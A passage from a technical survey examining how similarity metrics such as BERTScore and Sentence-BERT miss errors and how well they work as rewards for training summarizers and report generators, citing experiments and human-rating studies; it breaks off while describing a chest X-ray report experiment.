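The scores can also overlook errors in word order. Kaster, Zhao and Eger tested this in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021). They took 1,452 sentences with paraphrases in which professional translators had changed as much of the wording as they could. They then made a false version of each sentence by shuffling its nouns. "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California" became "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California". The scrambled sentences scored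 clearly higher than the paraphrases on the metrics they examined.

In a second test with 100 examples, the paraphrases shared nearly as many words with the original as the false sentences did. One false sentence reversed which of two companies had bought the other. The paraphrases tended to score higher in this test, although BERTScore favored the false sentences more than Sentence-BERT did. Reversing who did what therefore does not always give the false sentence a higher score. The scores fail mainly when the true sentence shares much less wording with the original.

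Hanna and Bojar found the same dependence on wording with errors made by real translation systems. Their data contained a faulty machine translation, a human correction of it, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. They then used the corrected version as the reference, which favored the faulty translation because the reference was an edited copy of it. BERTScore now ranked the independent translation above the faulty one only 44% to 50% of the time for six of the seven error types, and 73% of the time for untranslated words. BLEU did so less than 13% of the time for every type.

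A smaller set of German test sentences shows which errors are easiest to miss when the wording is close. BERTScore ranked a second good translation above every bad one in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It was always right when the bad translation had picked the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, and right in 86% of cases on names and technical terms. It was right in only 43% of cases on function words, where one bad translation had "You're crazy, or?" instead of "You're crazy, aren't you?". Some of these categories contain very few sentences, so the category percentages are rough.

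Hanna and Bojar concluded that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing several candidates from one system. Policy gradient, minimum risk training and GRPO all compare candidates from one system. But Chen and Eger's test is harsher than training, because they made the false texts by editing the reference. A generator does not see the reference, so its false outputs will rarely be near-copies of it. Its outputs also won't differ from each other by only one error, as the texts in *DEMETR* do. A similarity reward probably scores the wrong output higher in somewhere between 2% and 40% of comparisons, the rates these tests found. The share depends on how much the outputs vary in wording.

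### Truncated and copied summaries

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged whole sets of human-written texts and checked whether the average score fell. For summaries, they used 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with ten further human summaries as references. BERTScore passed most of the tests, including those that negated sentences, switched names within a summary or replaced a name with a generic phrase such as "a place". These results agree with those of *DEMETR*, where the damaged texts also differed from the originals only in the damage. They also mean that using a vague phrase when the exact name is available usually lowers the score, as the resignation example assumed.

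When He and colleagues cut words from the end of the summaries, BERTScore's $F$ did not fall as it should have, because a rise in precision canceled the drop in recall. They suggest that different summaries of an article tend to agree more in their openings than in their endings, so cutting the end removes the words with the poorest matches. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed the same test, but every metric passed it on individual translated sentences.

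A summarizer trained on $F$ may therefore lose no reward by leaving out the later facts. He et al. recommend giving recall more weight. But when they submitted the entire article as its summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177 and $F$ from 0.223 to 0.065, so a reward based only on recall would need a limit on length.

He and colleagues also ran an automatic search for harmful edits that BERTScore does not penalize. In one translation, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. The search found similar cases with pronouns and articles. But when the researchers turned these findings into general rules and applied them to the whole test set, the edits did not consistently escape a penalty. Because the failures depend on the particular sentence, they are hard to fix with a simple filter.

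### Shared topic and shared information

A summary can mention the right people and events but say the wrong things about them. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) examined how much credit ROUGE-1 and BERTScore would give such a summary. Both scores add up matches between words, so Deutsch and Roth could calculate how much of each total came from each kind of match.

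One study used summaries in which experts had marked phrases with the fact each expresses. A match between a word in the output and a word in the reference reflects shared information if both words belong to phrases marked with the same fact. On a standard set of news summaries from 2008, such matches made up an average of 25% of the ROUGE-1 total and 15% of the BERTScore total. The rest came from matches between phrases that state different facts, or from words outside any marked phrase.

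Deutsch and Roth then sorted the matches by grammar. They counted matches on nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, numbers and words in noun phrases as signs of a shared topic. To count as shared information, a match had to include a verb together with its subject, its object or both. If one summary has "Reese ran" and the other "Reese sprinted", the match on "Reese" counts as information only if the score also matches "ran" with "sprinted". Stopwords, such as "the" and "of", had a separate category. The table gives each category's percentage of the total score for the 2008 summaries and for CNN and Daily Mail summaries from two systems.

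| Type of match | ROUGE-1, 2008 | BERTScore, 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | BERTScore, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6 | 57.9 | 75.0 | 59.2 |
| Stopwords | 54.6 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 28.7 |
| Information | 2.2 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

The columns do not add up to 100 because a match can belong to several categories. "The" in a noun phrase, for example, counts under both topic and stopwords.

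The information category is narrow. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that it misses facts in phrases such as "the Turkish journalist", and it may also miss paraphrases with a different grammatical structure. The 15% from the expert markings is therefore a better estimate than the 0.9%, though it may still make BERTScore look worse than it is. Even unrelated texts get fairly high raw scores, so part of the total is much the same for every summary. That part reduces the share that comes from information but does not affect which of two summaries scores higher. Rewards depend on the differences between summaries' scores, which Deutsch and Roth did not break down by category.

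Kaster and colleagues studied the differences with a regression. For thousands of sentence pairs, they predicted the score from four measures of similarity:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{meaning} + \beta\,\text{syntax} + \gamma\,\text{word overlap} + \delta\,\text{word form} + \epsilon.$$

Kaster and colleagues used human ratings to measure meaning and a count of shared single words to measure overlap. They standardized all the variables, so each weight is the number of standard deviations the score changes when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

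Four measures, including word overlap and meaning, together explained 74% of the variation in BERTScore on machine translations, where word overlap had a weight of 0.61 and meaning had 0.27. On English sentence pairs rated for similarity, the four measures explained 69%, and the weights were 0.67 and 0.12. By this analysis, BERTScore still depends heavily on the shared words it was supposed to make less important.

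The regression probably overstates that dependence somewhat, because human ratings of single sentences are noisy while a word count is exact. Texts with similar meanings also tend to share words, so some of the effect of meaning that the ratings miss shows up as an effect of the word count. But the test with scrambled sentences also suggests that dependence, and it does not rely on human ratings.

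### Sentence embeddings and negation

Sentence-BERT depends less on shared words than BERTScore does. In the same regression, its cosine had a weight of 0.37 for meaning and 0.22 for word overlap on translations, and 0.73 for meaning and 0.14 for overlap on the similarity pairs. One reason may be that it was trained on sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction. BERTScore compares individual word pieces from a network without that training, so an identical word nearly always gets a high cosine.

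However, less dependence on shared words does not guarantee that a negated sentence will get a low score. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning, at 0.96 on a scale up to 1. The negation of the original sentence should score much lower than this paraphrase, but most of the general-purpose embedding models in the comparison failed to rank the paraphrase higher. This single example shows that the problem affects many models and was still present in 2025, but not how often it happens.

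Further training can reduce embedding models' errors on negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), a fine-tuned version of a common embedding model outperformed other models of similar size on negation benchmarks but did about as well as they did on a general benchmark of 56 datasets. Such a model could make a better reward, but the result also means that general benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model handles negation.

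A larger network alone may not solve the problem, because developers now often build embedding models from large language models, which also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that in 37% to 71% of cases, recent models repeated their original answer after the question was negated, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". The experiment examined answers, not similarity scores, so these percentages are not error rates for a reward.

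Chen and Eger provide some indirect evidence about wrong names and numbers. They included SentSim, a metric that combines sentence embeddings with word matching. The version that uses BERTScore's matching ranked the true paraphrase above the false copy in 68.1% of translation cases, compared with 65.3% for BERTScore alone, so adding sentence embeddings made little difference.

### Agreement with human ratings

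BERTScore became popular because it agrees with human judges better than BLEU does. Zhang and colleagues tested both metrics on translations into English from seven languages, and BERTScore correlated more strongly with human ratings of individual sentences for every language. The correlations for BERTScore and BLEU were 0.53 and 0.42 for German, and 0.24 and 0.18 for Chinese.

In summarization, how well the scores agree with human ratings depends on which quality people rate. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems. The table gives the rank correlations between the systems' average ratings and their average automatic scores, which were computed with eleven references per article.

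| Score | Relevance | Fluency | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore $F$ | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For relevance, the tau between BERTScore's $F$ and the experts was 0.43, which means they agreed on about 71% of pairs. For factual consistency they agreed on about 52%, little better than chance.

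Recall seems to do much better, with a correlation of 0.66 with consistency. But the average length of the passages that a system copies from the article has a correlation of 0.65 with consistency, and measuring it doesn't require a reference. Systems that copy more make fewer factual mistakes and also tend to include more of what the references contain, so recall may correlate with consistency only because it reflects copying. The data cover only 16 systems, which is too few to tell whether this is the reason.

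Pooling summaries from different news sources can make a score seem to detect factual errors when it does not. If one source has easier articles and references that are easier to match, its summaries will have fewer errors and higher scores, so scores will correlate with factual accuracy even if they do not respond to errors. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) addresses this with a protocol that controls for differences between datasets. Its benchmark has 2,250 summaries with labels for the type of factual error in each sentence, so researchers can check a metric against one type at a time.

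A score can also correlate well with human ratings while ignoring an error completely, provided the error is rare. Suppose readers' ratings depend on general quality $Q$, with a standard deviation of 1, and drop by $c$ points when a text contains a wrong number. A fraction $p$ of texts has a wrong number, regardless of their general quality. If a score measures $Q$ perfectly but takes no account of the number, its correlation with the ratings is

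$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With a heavy penalty of $c = 2$, the correlation is 0.92 when 5% of texts contain a wrong number, which would give a researcher no reason to suspect a problem. The correlation falls to 0.71 when half of the texts contain one. Training on the score could make wrong numbers this common, because it does nothing to keep them rare. A correlation measured on the outputs of older systems may therefore not hold for a system trained on the score.

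Comparing whole systems hides such errors even more. If every system gets numbers wrong about equally often, all their average ratings fall by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Similarly, Deutsch and Roth found that a version of ROUGE that counts only noun phrases, and so mainly measures topics, had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of whole systems, almost the same as the 0.80 for full ROUGE. Noun phrases alone give little information about what happened, but systems that choose the right topics also tend to be better in other ways.

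These findings do not make BERTScore a bad metric for its usual purpose, comparing average scores over a test set. He and colleagues point out that BLEU passed all their tests on translation but still agrees less well with human ratings than newer metrics. In their view, a failed test means only that a metric needs improvement in that respect, and they recommend combining metrics with different weaknesses.

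The choice of network also affects which errors a score overlooks. He et al. tested MAUVE, another embedding-based score, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. When they replaced ten consecutive tokens in the middle of each text with random ones, MAUVE fell by only 6.5% with vectors from GPT-2 but by almost 90% with vectors from RoBERTa. BERTScore already uses RoBERTa for English, so improving it would require a change other than switching to RoBERTa.

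Chen and Eger scored texts with networks trained for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. Scores from two such networks ranked the true paraphrase above the false copy in 85% and 87% of the translation cases, compared with 65% for BERTScore. But their correlations with human ratings of individual translations were only 0.45 and 0.44, compared with 0.62 for BERTScore. They then averaged the two kinds of score, with a weight of 0.2 for inference and 0.8 for BERTScore. The combined score's correlation with human ratings was about 4% higher than BERTScore's, and its accuracy on the altered texts was about 24% higher.

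## Did summarization systems trained on these rewards write better summaries?

In the first experiment of this kind, in 2019, Li and colleagues trained a summarizer on BERTScore. Human judges preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE and likelihood, for both relevance and fluency. But the ROUGE-trained system repeated itself so much that the result may not hold for a summarizer with ordinary safeguards against repetition. Later experiments with stronger summarizers found smaller improvements, which may be due to chance or to something other than the reward.

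### Six ways to train one summarizer

Li and colleagues used a *pointer network*, which can copy words from the article as well as choose them from its own vocabulary, so it can write names it has never seen before. The network was small and did not start from a pretrained language model. They trained it on two datasets, Gigaword and the CNN and Daily Mail collection. Gigaword has 3.8 million short news texts, each with a one-sentence summary much like a headline. For CNN and Daily Mail, they cut each article to 400 tokens and limited summaries to 100 tokens.

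The first model was trained to maximize likelihood. Five others started from it and continued with self-critical training, which rewards a sampled summary for scoring higher than the model's own greedy output. Three of the five used only this objective, with ROUGE-L, BERTScore's $F$, or an equal mix of the two as the reward. The other two used one score each and combined the reward objective with likelihood in the loss, giving the reward objective a weight of 0.998 or more. The table gives the results on test data, with both scores multiplied by 100.

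| Training | Gigaword BERTScore | Gigaword ROUGE-L | CNN/Daily Mail BERTScore | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 65.78 | 40.77 | 62.77 | 29.46 |
| ROUGE | 61.46 | 42.73 | 60.11 | 33.89 |
| ROUGE and likelihood | 66.50 | 42.72 | 61.38 | 33.07 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE | 66.48 | 42.95 | 65.01 | 33.61 |
| BERTScore and likelihood | 67.02 | 42.29 | 66.64 | 31.28 |
| BERTScore | 67.06 | 41.73 | 66.93 | 30.96 |

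Li and colleagues chose a mix of ROUGE and likelihood as their baseline because Paulus and colleagues had found that likelihood keeps a ROUGE-trained summarizer readable. On CNN/Daily Mail, training on BERTScore alone gave a higher BERTScore than the baseline (66.93 compared with 61.38) but a lower ROUGE-L (30.96 compared with 33.07).

Training on BERTScore also raised the word-overlap score, from the likelihood model's 29.46 to 30.96, though training on ROUGE raised it more. But training on ROUGE alone pushed BERTScore below the likelihood model's level on both datasets.

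The choice of baseline makes the gain in BERTScore look larger. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gain is 5.55 points over the baseline but only 4.16 over the plain likelihood model. The judges never saw the likelihood model's summaries, so we can't tell from their votes whether BERTScore training improved on the model it started from.

### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues drew 500 test items at random and recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The judges saw the article and two summaries, one from the baseline and one from a BERTScore-trained model, but not the reference summary. They chose which summary was more relevant to the article and which was more fluent, or called a tie. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of votes for the BERTScore-trained model, the baseline, and a tie.

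| Training | Question | Gigaword | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Relevance | 45.4 / 27.2 / 27.4 | 48.7 / 38.5 / 12.8 |
| BERTScore | Fluency | 45.4 / 28.8 / 25.8 | 54.0 / 31.7 / 14.3 |
| BERTScore and likelihood | Relevance | 31.0 / 25.2 / 43.8 | 51.1 / 34.1 / 14.8 |
| BERTScore and likelihood | Fluency | 40.2 / 19.6 / 40.2 | 55.8 / 28.5 / 15.6 |

The BERTScore-trained models won every comparison. The closest result on CNN/Daily Mail was relevance for the model trained on BERTScore alone. A *sign test* can assess whether chance could explain that result by leaving out the ties and calculating how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the remaining votes.

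Suppose there was one vote per item. Then the BERTScore-trained model got 48.7% of 500 votes, or 243.5, and the baseline got 192.5. That leaves 436 votes without ties. If the judges had no preference, each model would get 218 votes on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{436}/2 \approx 10.44$. The result is

$$z = \frac{243.5 - 218}{10.44} \approx 2.44$$

standard deviations from an even split. A fair coin would land that far out, in either direction, about 1.5% of the time, so the preference is probably real. It is also modest, since the BERTScore-trained model won 56% of the votes that were not ties.

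The half votes show that CNN/Daily Mail cannot have had exactly one vote per item. But the conclusion depends little on the number of votes, because with the same percentages and any total above about 320 independent votes, chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

The fluency result is much stronger. The same calculation gives $z \approx 5.4$, which chance would produce less than once in a million times. The weakest of the eight results is relevance on Gigaword for the model trained on BERTScore and likelihood. Its percentages do match whole votes, 155 against 126, and chance would produce such a split about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the improvements as significant without giving a test, but this one is not significant at the usual 5% level. A sign test also covers only the models already trained, so it cannot show whether a second training run would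 produce the same preference.

These votes are the best evidence that BERTScore has an advantage over ROUGE as a reward. Training on ROUGE alone had made summaries hard to read, but a model trained on BERTScore alone wrote more fluently than a baseline that had likelihood training. The judges did not compare the two BERTScore-trained models directly, but both did about equally well against the baseline on CNN/Daily Mail.

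### Repetition in the baseline

On CNN/Daily Mail, 66.82% of the five-word sequences in the baseline's summaries were repeats, compared with 22.03% for the model trained on BERTScore alone.

The baseline repeated so much partly because Li and colleagues left out a standard safeguard. Paulus and colleagues had stopped their system from writing any three-word sequence twice in a summary, which also prevents five-word sequences from repeating. Li and colleagues dropped this rule to measure how much each model repeats without it. That is a sensible way to study training, but it meant the judges compared summaries that hardly anyone would want to use.

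Repetition could easily explain both preferences. A summary that repeats itself is less fluent, and it is also less relevant because a system limited to 100 tokens has less room for other facts. The preference might have been much smaller if both systems had used the rule, but Li and colleagues did not run that comparison. They also give no repetition figure for the likelihood model, so we don't know whether BERTScore training fixed repetition that the model already had or ROUGE training made it worse.

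The results on Gigaword suggest that reduced repetition does not fully explain the gains in fluency. Gigaword summaries are a single sentence, so Li and colleagues counted repeated words instead of repeated sequences. The baseline repeated 11.57% of its words, while the model trained on BERTScore and likelihood repeated 20.15%. The judges still found that model more fluent, by 40.2% to 19.6%. The count is a crude measure of bad writing, because some repeated words, such as "to", are harmless.

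The improvement in BERTScore on Gigaword was also of a kind that readers might notice, because it was mostly in recall. The model trained on BERTScore alone scored one point higher than the baseline on recall but only 0.1 higher on precision. Zhang and colleagues had compared BERTScore with human ratings of shortened texts. They found that recall had a correlation of 0.64 with how well a text kept the original meaning, compared with 0.36 for precision, while precision was the better guide to grammar. The judges preferred the model about equally on relevance and fluency, although these correlations suggest they should have noticed better content more than better grammar.

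### What BERTScore rewarded in single headlines

In one of the four Gigaword examples that Li and colleagues print, the reference is "sensex falls in bombay stock exchange". The baseline wrote "sensitive index down on bombay stock exchange", and the BERTScore-trained models changed "down" to "drops". The new wording is more grammatical and closer to "falls", and BERTScore rose from 70.03 to 73.92. ROUGE-L was 45.62 for both versions because neither word is in the reference, so a ROUGE reward would not have encouraged the change.

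Another example, about Sweden's vote on adopting the euro, went less well. The reference is "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro". All three systems began with "eu finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to" and ended differently.

| Training | Ending | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE and likelihood | euro | 96.63 |
| BERTScore | euro euro | 95.05 |
| BERTScore and likelihood | adopting euro | 90.38 |

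Repeating "euro" is a mistake, and it lowers the score by 1.58 points. Including "adopting" lowers the score by 6.25 points because the reference omits it, even though the word is correct and comes from the article. If a model's greedy output were "adopting euro" and it sampled "euro euro", self-critical training would make "euro euro" more probable.

Li and colleagues point out that this headline is not typical, and the model trained on BERTScore alone repeated fewer words than the other models they measured. But the reward did behave as the formula predicts. A second "euro" can match the same word in the reference as the first, so repeating it lowers the score only a little, while an accurate detail that the reference leaves out has no close match. In a third example, the clumsy phrase "wins victory" scored only 0.15 points less than "takes victory".

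The BERTScore-trained model also copied less. On CNN/Daily Mail, 41.35% of its five-word sequences did not appear in the article, compared with 21.32% for the baseline. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement in diversity, and it may well be, but a new sequence can be either a good paraphrase or an invention. Nobody rated the summaries for factual consistency, and a judge could reasonably call a summary relevant if it described the right event but got a detail wrong. Fabbri and colleagues had found that systems that copy longer passages tend to be more consistent with the article, so a model that copies this much less needs a factual check.

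### Sentence similarity as a reward in Turkish

ROUGE is particularly unsuitable for Turkish, which adds endings to words to mark their role in the sentence. For example, two ways of saying "I want to call the embassy" share only the word for "I want". Both use the same word for "embassy", but it counts as a mismatch because the two verbs for "call" require different endings on it.

Beken Fikri, Oflazer and Yanıkoğlu (2023) tried sentence similarity as a reward for Turkish news summaries in *Abstractive summarization with deep reinforcement learning using semantic similarity rewards*. They built two scorers, a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder, from a Turkish version of BERT. They trained both on Turkish translations of English datasets, first on sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction, then on pairs that people had rated for similarity.

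They first checked the scorers against human ratings of 50 summaries from an existing system. The table gives the correlations.

| Score | Relevance | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.60 | 0.40 |

BERTScore was the only score without a statistically significant correlation with consistency. This agrees with the near-zero correlation that Fabbri and colleagues found in English. But the test is too small to rank the scores reliably. With 50 summaries, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.49, which includes the cross-encoder's 0.40. The average consistency rating was also 4.5 out of 5, so there were few inconsistent summaries to detect.

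Beken Fikri and colleagues then trained mT5, a pretrained network that covers 101 languages, on about 249,000 Turkish news articles. After 15 passes of likelihood training, they trained one version for another pass with likelihood alone and others for another pass with a mixed loss that gave a similarity or ROUGE-L reward a weight of 0.95. This design is better than comparing a reward-trained model with its own starting point, because every version gets the same amount of training.

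The scores hardly changed. Training on the bi-encoder gave a bi-encoder score of 66.68, compared with 66.39 after one more pass of likelihood training. Training on the cross-encoder raised the cross-encoder score from 59.23 to 59.29. BERTScore fell by 0.12 and 0.14 points in the two experiments, although the paper's conclusion lists it among the scores that improved. A single pass may have been too short, and the researchers lacked the computing time to continue.

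### How much 50 articles can show

Five native speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. The similarity reward was the bi-encoder for 25 of the articles and the cross-encoder for the rest.

| Final pass | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.94 | 3.18 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.02 | 3.28 | 3.09 | 3.13 |
| Similarity reward | 3.08 | 3.47 | 3.20 | 3.25 |

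The similarity reward came first on every question, with its largest lead over likelihood on factual consistency. However, the average lead was only 0.19 points, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.17 to 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Beken Fikri and colleagues do not report a significance test for these ratings, but a rough one is possible. Assume that the standard deviation $s$ describes individual ratings. With $n$ articles, $k$ raters and agreement $\alpha$, the standard error of the difference between two systems' averages is about

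$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(1+(k-1)\alpha\big)}{nk}} = 1.2\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.8}{250}} \approx 0.14,$$

where $\alpha = 0.2$. The lead of 0.19 is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually ask for at least 2. On the same assumptions, a study would need around 225 articles to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since the same people rated all the summaries of an article. Comparing the summaries article by article would remove some of the noise, but that requires the individual ratings.

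The ROUGE-L results also suggest a lot of noise. The model trained with the ROUGE-L reward averaged 0.07 points below the likelihood-trained model on the first 25 articles and 0.20 points above it on the other 25. The two groups used slightly different starting models, but these had nearly the same automatic scores. The 0.27-point difference between the groups is larger than the similarity reward's lead over likelihood training.

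Any real improvement would also be smaller across the whole test set than in this sample, because the researchers chose only articles for which the versions had written different summaries. This left out the articles where the reward made no difference to the summary.

In one printed example, the article describes a robber who took a shop worker hostage "in the capital, Tbilisi", without naming the country. The likelihood version's summary placed Tbilisi in Italy and falsely stated that three people had been detained. The summary from the version trained on the cross-encoder correctly stated that the suspect let the woman go and surrendered, but it also called Tbilisi the capital of Italy. It had the highest score of the three, 72.70. The ROUGE-L version's summary, which put Tbilisi in the Turkish province of Antalya, scored 72.69. The reference states that the robbery happened in Georgia,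 so the scorer had the information needed to penalize both wrong locations.

In another example, from the bi-encoder experiment, the summary from the model trained on likelihood mentioned only that people had found two dead squirrels hanging from a tree. The summary from the model trained on similarity also included the police search for whoever did it, which is in the reference, and its bi-encoder score was 89.62, compared with 63.03 for the first summary. In both examples, the model trained on similarity produced the summary that covered more of the story.

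### Similarity losses in stronger English summarizers

Yoon, Yeo and colleagues (2020) reported a more positive result in *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better*, but it is weak evidence because they later withdrew the model. They started from BART, a large pretrained network that already summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles well, and trained it for six more passes on the sum of a likelihood loss and a similarity loss. ROUGE-L rose from 40.82 to 41.53. Crowd workers' average rating of summaries of 50 articles rose from 70.17 to 73.31 on a scale from 0 to 100.

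The design had weaknesses even apart from the withdrawal. There was no version of BART with six more passes of likelihood training alone, so the extra training could have caused the improvement. The formula for the similarity score also has a flaw. A language model turns the reference and the output into separate vectors $e_r$ and $e_y$, and a linear layer then combines them:

$$\text{score} = w_r \cdot e_r + w_y \cdot e_y + b.$$

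When the summary changes, only the middle term changes, and that term does not depend on the reference. According to the formula, the loss therefore could not have rewarded similarity to the reference. It could only favor summaries with certain features, whatever the reference contained. The layer's weights came from the network that Böhm and colleagues had trained to predict human ratings, so the layer may have worked as a general measure of quality.

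In *Sequence Level Contrastive Learning for Text Summarization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also added a similarity objective to BART. They treated the article, the reference and the model's own summary as three versions of the same meaning, and trained the model to make them more similar to each other. Human raters judged the summaries more faithful to the article than those of the same model trained without this objective. However, the training also compared the summary with the article, so the improvement may not have come from similarity to the reference.

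### The learning method can decide the result

Other experiments suggest that a good reward can fail because of the training method. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, trained PEGASUS, another large pretrained summarizer, with a ROUGE-L reward on nine datasets. One method ignored every sample that scored below the greedy output, and the other was a form of minimum risk training with two or three candidates. Both raised ROUGE on most of the datasets, though often only slightly. On the full CNN/Daily Mail data, ROUGE-L rose from 37.94 to at most 38.28.

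Parnell and colleagues kept ROUGE as the reward partly because training on BERTScore had not given the best ROUGE scores in Li and colleagues' experiment. They concluded that researchers should choose a reward that matches their evaluation metric. This makes sense if the aim is a high ROUGE score, but it does not show which reward produces better summaries. They had no human ratings, and they left BERTScore for future work.

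Their results show that a summarizer can start copying less without a similarity reward, which bears on the new wording that Li and colleagues observed. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share of three-word sequences in the summaries that were not in the article rose by up to 13.8 percentage points with ROUGE as the reward.

Parnell and colleagues also found that too much weight on the reward can ruin a model. While choosing the weights for the mixed loss, they trained on the full CNN/Daily Mail data with the simplest form of policy gradient. ROUGE-1 on the validation data fell from 35.56 when the reward objective had a weight of 0.1 to 3.50 when it had a weight of 0.9, even though ROUGE was the reward.

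A year later, the same researchers reported a more direct comparison in *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2022). They trained a system to summarize several news articles at once. The reward was ROUGE-L plus a term for *coverage*, which is high when the summary takes its phrases evenly from all the articles. They used this reward with plain policy gradient and with RELAX, which makes the updates less noisy by training a small extra network to predict the reward.

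The summaries were evaluated with METEOR, a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms, because ROUGE-L was already part of the reward. On one dataset, plain policy gradient lowered METEOR from 29.61 to 29.02, while RELAX raised it to 30.53 with the same reward. Training on more examples did not help. The average ROUGE score on validation data rose from 29.84 before reward training to 30.09 after 1,000 examples, then fell to 29.80 after 2,000.

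Both papers make it harder to interpret the experiments that used similarity rewards, although neither used one itself. Li et al. and Beken Fikri et al. used only self-critical training. With another training method, the tiny gains in Turkish might have been larger, and ROUGE might have damaged the 2019 baseline less.

A summarizer trained on ROUGE can still gain on BERTScore. *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (2023) describes a system trained on ROUGE to summarize chat conversations. Its BERTScore and average human rating were both higher than those of the model it started from and of the strongest competing method. The human test covered 50 conversations with three raters each, so it is no more conclusive than the Turkish one.

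### References that are worse than the summaries

A similarity reward assumes that the reference is a good summary, but readers often don't think the CNN and Daily Mail references are. Crowd workers in the study by Yoon and colleagues gave the references an average score of 60.33, almost ten points below ordinary BART. This comparison does not involve the withdrawn model. On relevance, which in this study included accuracy, the references scored 55.96 and BART scored 70.71.

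The references in this collection are bullet points that appeared with the headline, so they often leave out information that is already in the headline. One article is about the fashion model Alessandra Ambrosio and her new advertising campaign, but its reference begins "Mother-of-two, 34, snapped up to front Dafiti's AW15 campaign" and never names her. A good summary would name her, but the name has no close match in the reference and would probably lower BERTScore's precision. Training a summarizer to match references like these can make its summaries worse if they were already better than the references.

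This matters more for today's language models than it did for a small pointer network. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) used BERTScore to compare summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with eleven human references per article. Recall was 0.59, but precision was only 0.34, for an $F$ of 0.41. A language model that rated the same summaries without relying on the references gave them high marks. The paper attributes the low BERTScore to paraphrasing and differences in style, and cites earlier studies in which BERTScore also underrated summaries by large language models.

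If researchers trained such a model on $F$, its low precision would be the easiest thing to improve. The model could raise precision by dropping content that the references leave out and by copying the references' style, whether or not readers wanted either change.

Some newer work avoids the problem by replacing the similarity score. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses a language model's ratings of a summary's content, made piece by piece, to train summarizers to rank better summaries above worse ones. Users can ask for a more complete summary, a more concise one, or a balance of the two. A single similarity score can't offer that choice because it combines missing content and extra content into one number.

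## Do similarity rewards make generated text more factual?

Similarity rewards have usually led systems to state more of the facts in the reference. In the experiment that allows the most detailed count, they also led the system to make many more false statements.

In tests on fixed texts, similarity rewards often score a false text nearly as high as a true one, or higher. The evidence that training on these rewards increases factual errors is thinner and more mixed. If a wrong fact scores even slightly below the right one, training still favors the right one, though weakly, and the system may keep its old error rate. Errors should increase where a wrong statement scores higher than what the system would otherwise have written, which may be nothing at all. Li and colleagues trained summarizers on BERTScore, but nobody measured the factuality of the summaries, so that work doesn't show whether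 errors increased.

### X-ray reports trained almost entirely on BERTScore

Chest X-ray reports are a good test because a program can check which diseases they mention. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020), Miura, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to write the findings section of a radiologist's report from the images. They trained it on about 152,000 reports from the public MIMIC-CXR collection and tested it on another 2,347.

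The models were first trained on likelihood, then with self-critical training on several rewards. One version gave BERTScore's $F$ a weight of 0.99 and likelihood a weight of 0.01. Another used the same weights but replaced BERTScore with CIDEr, a word-overlap score that counts rarer phrases more heavily.

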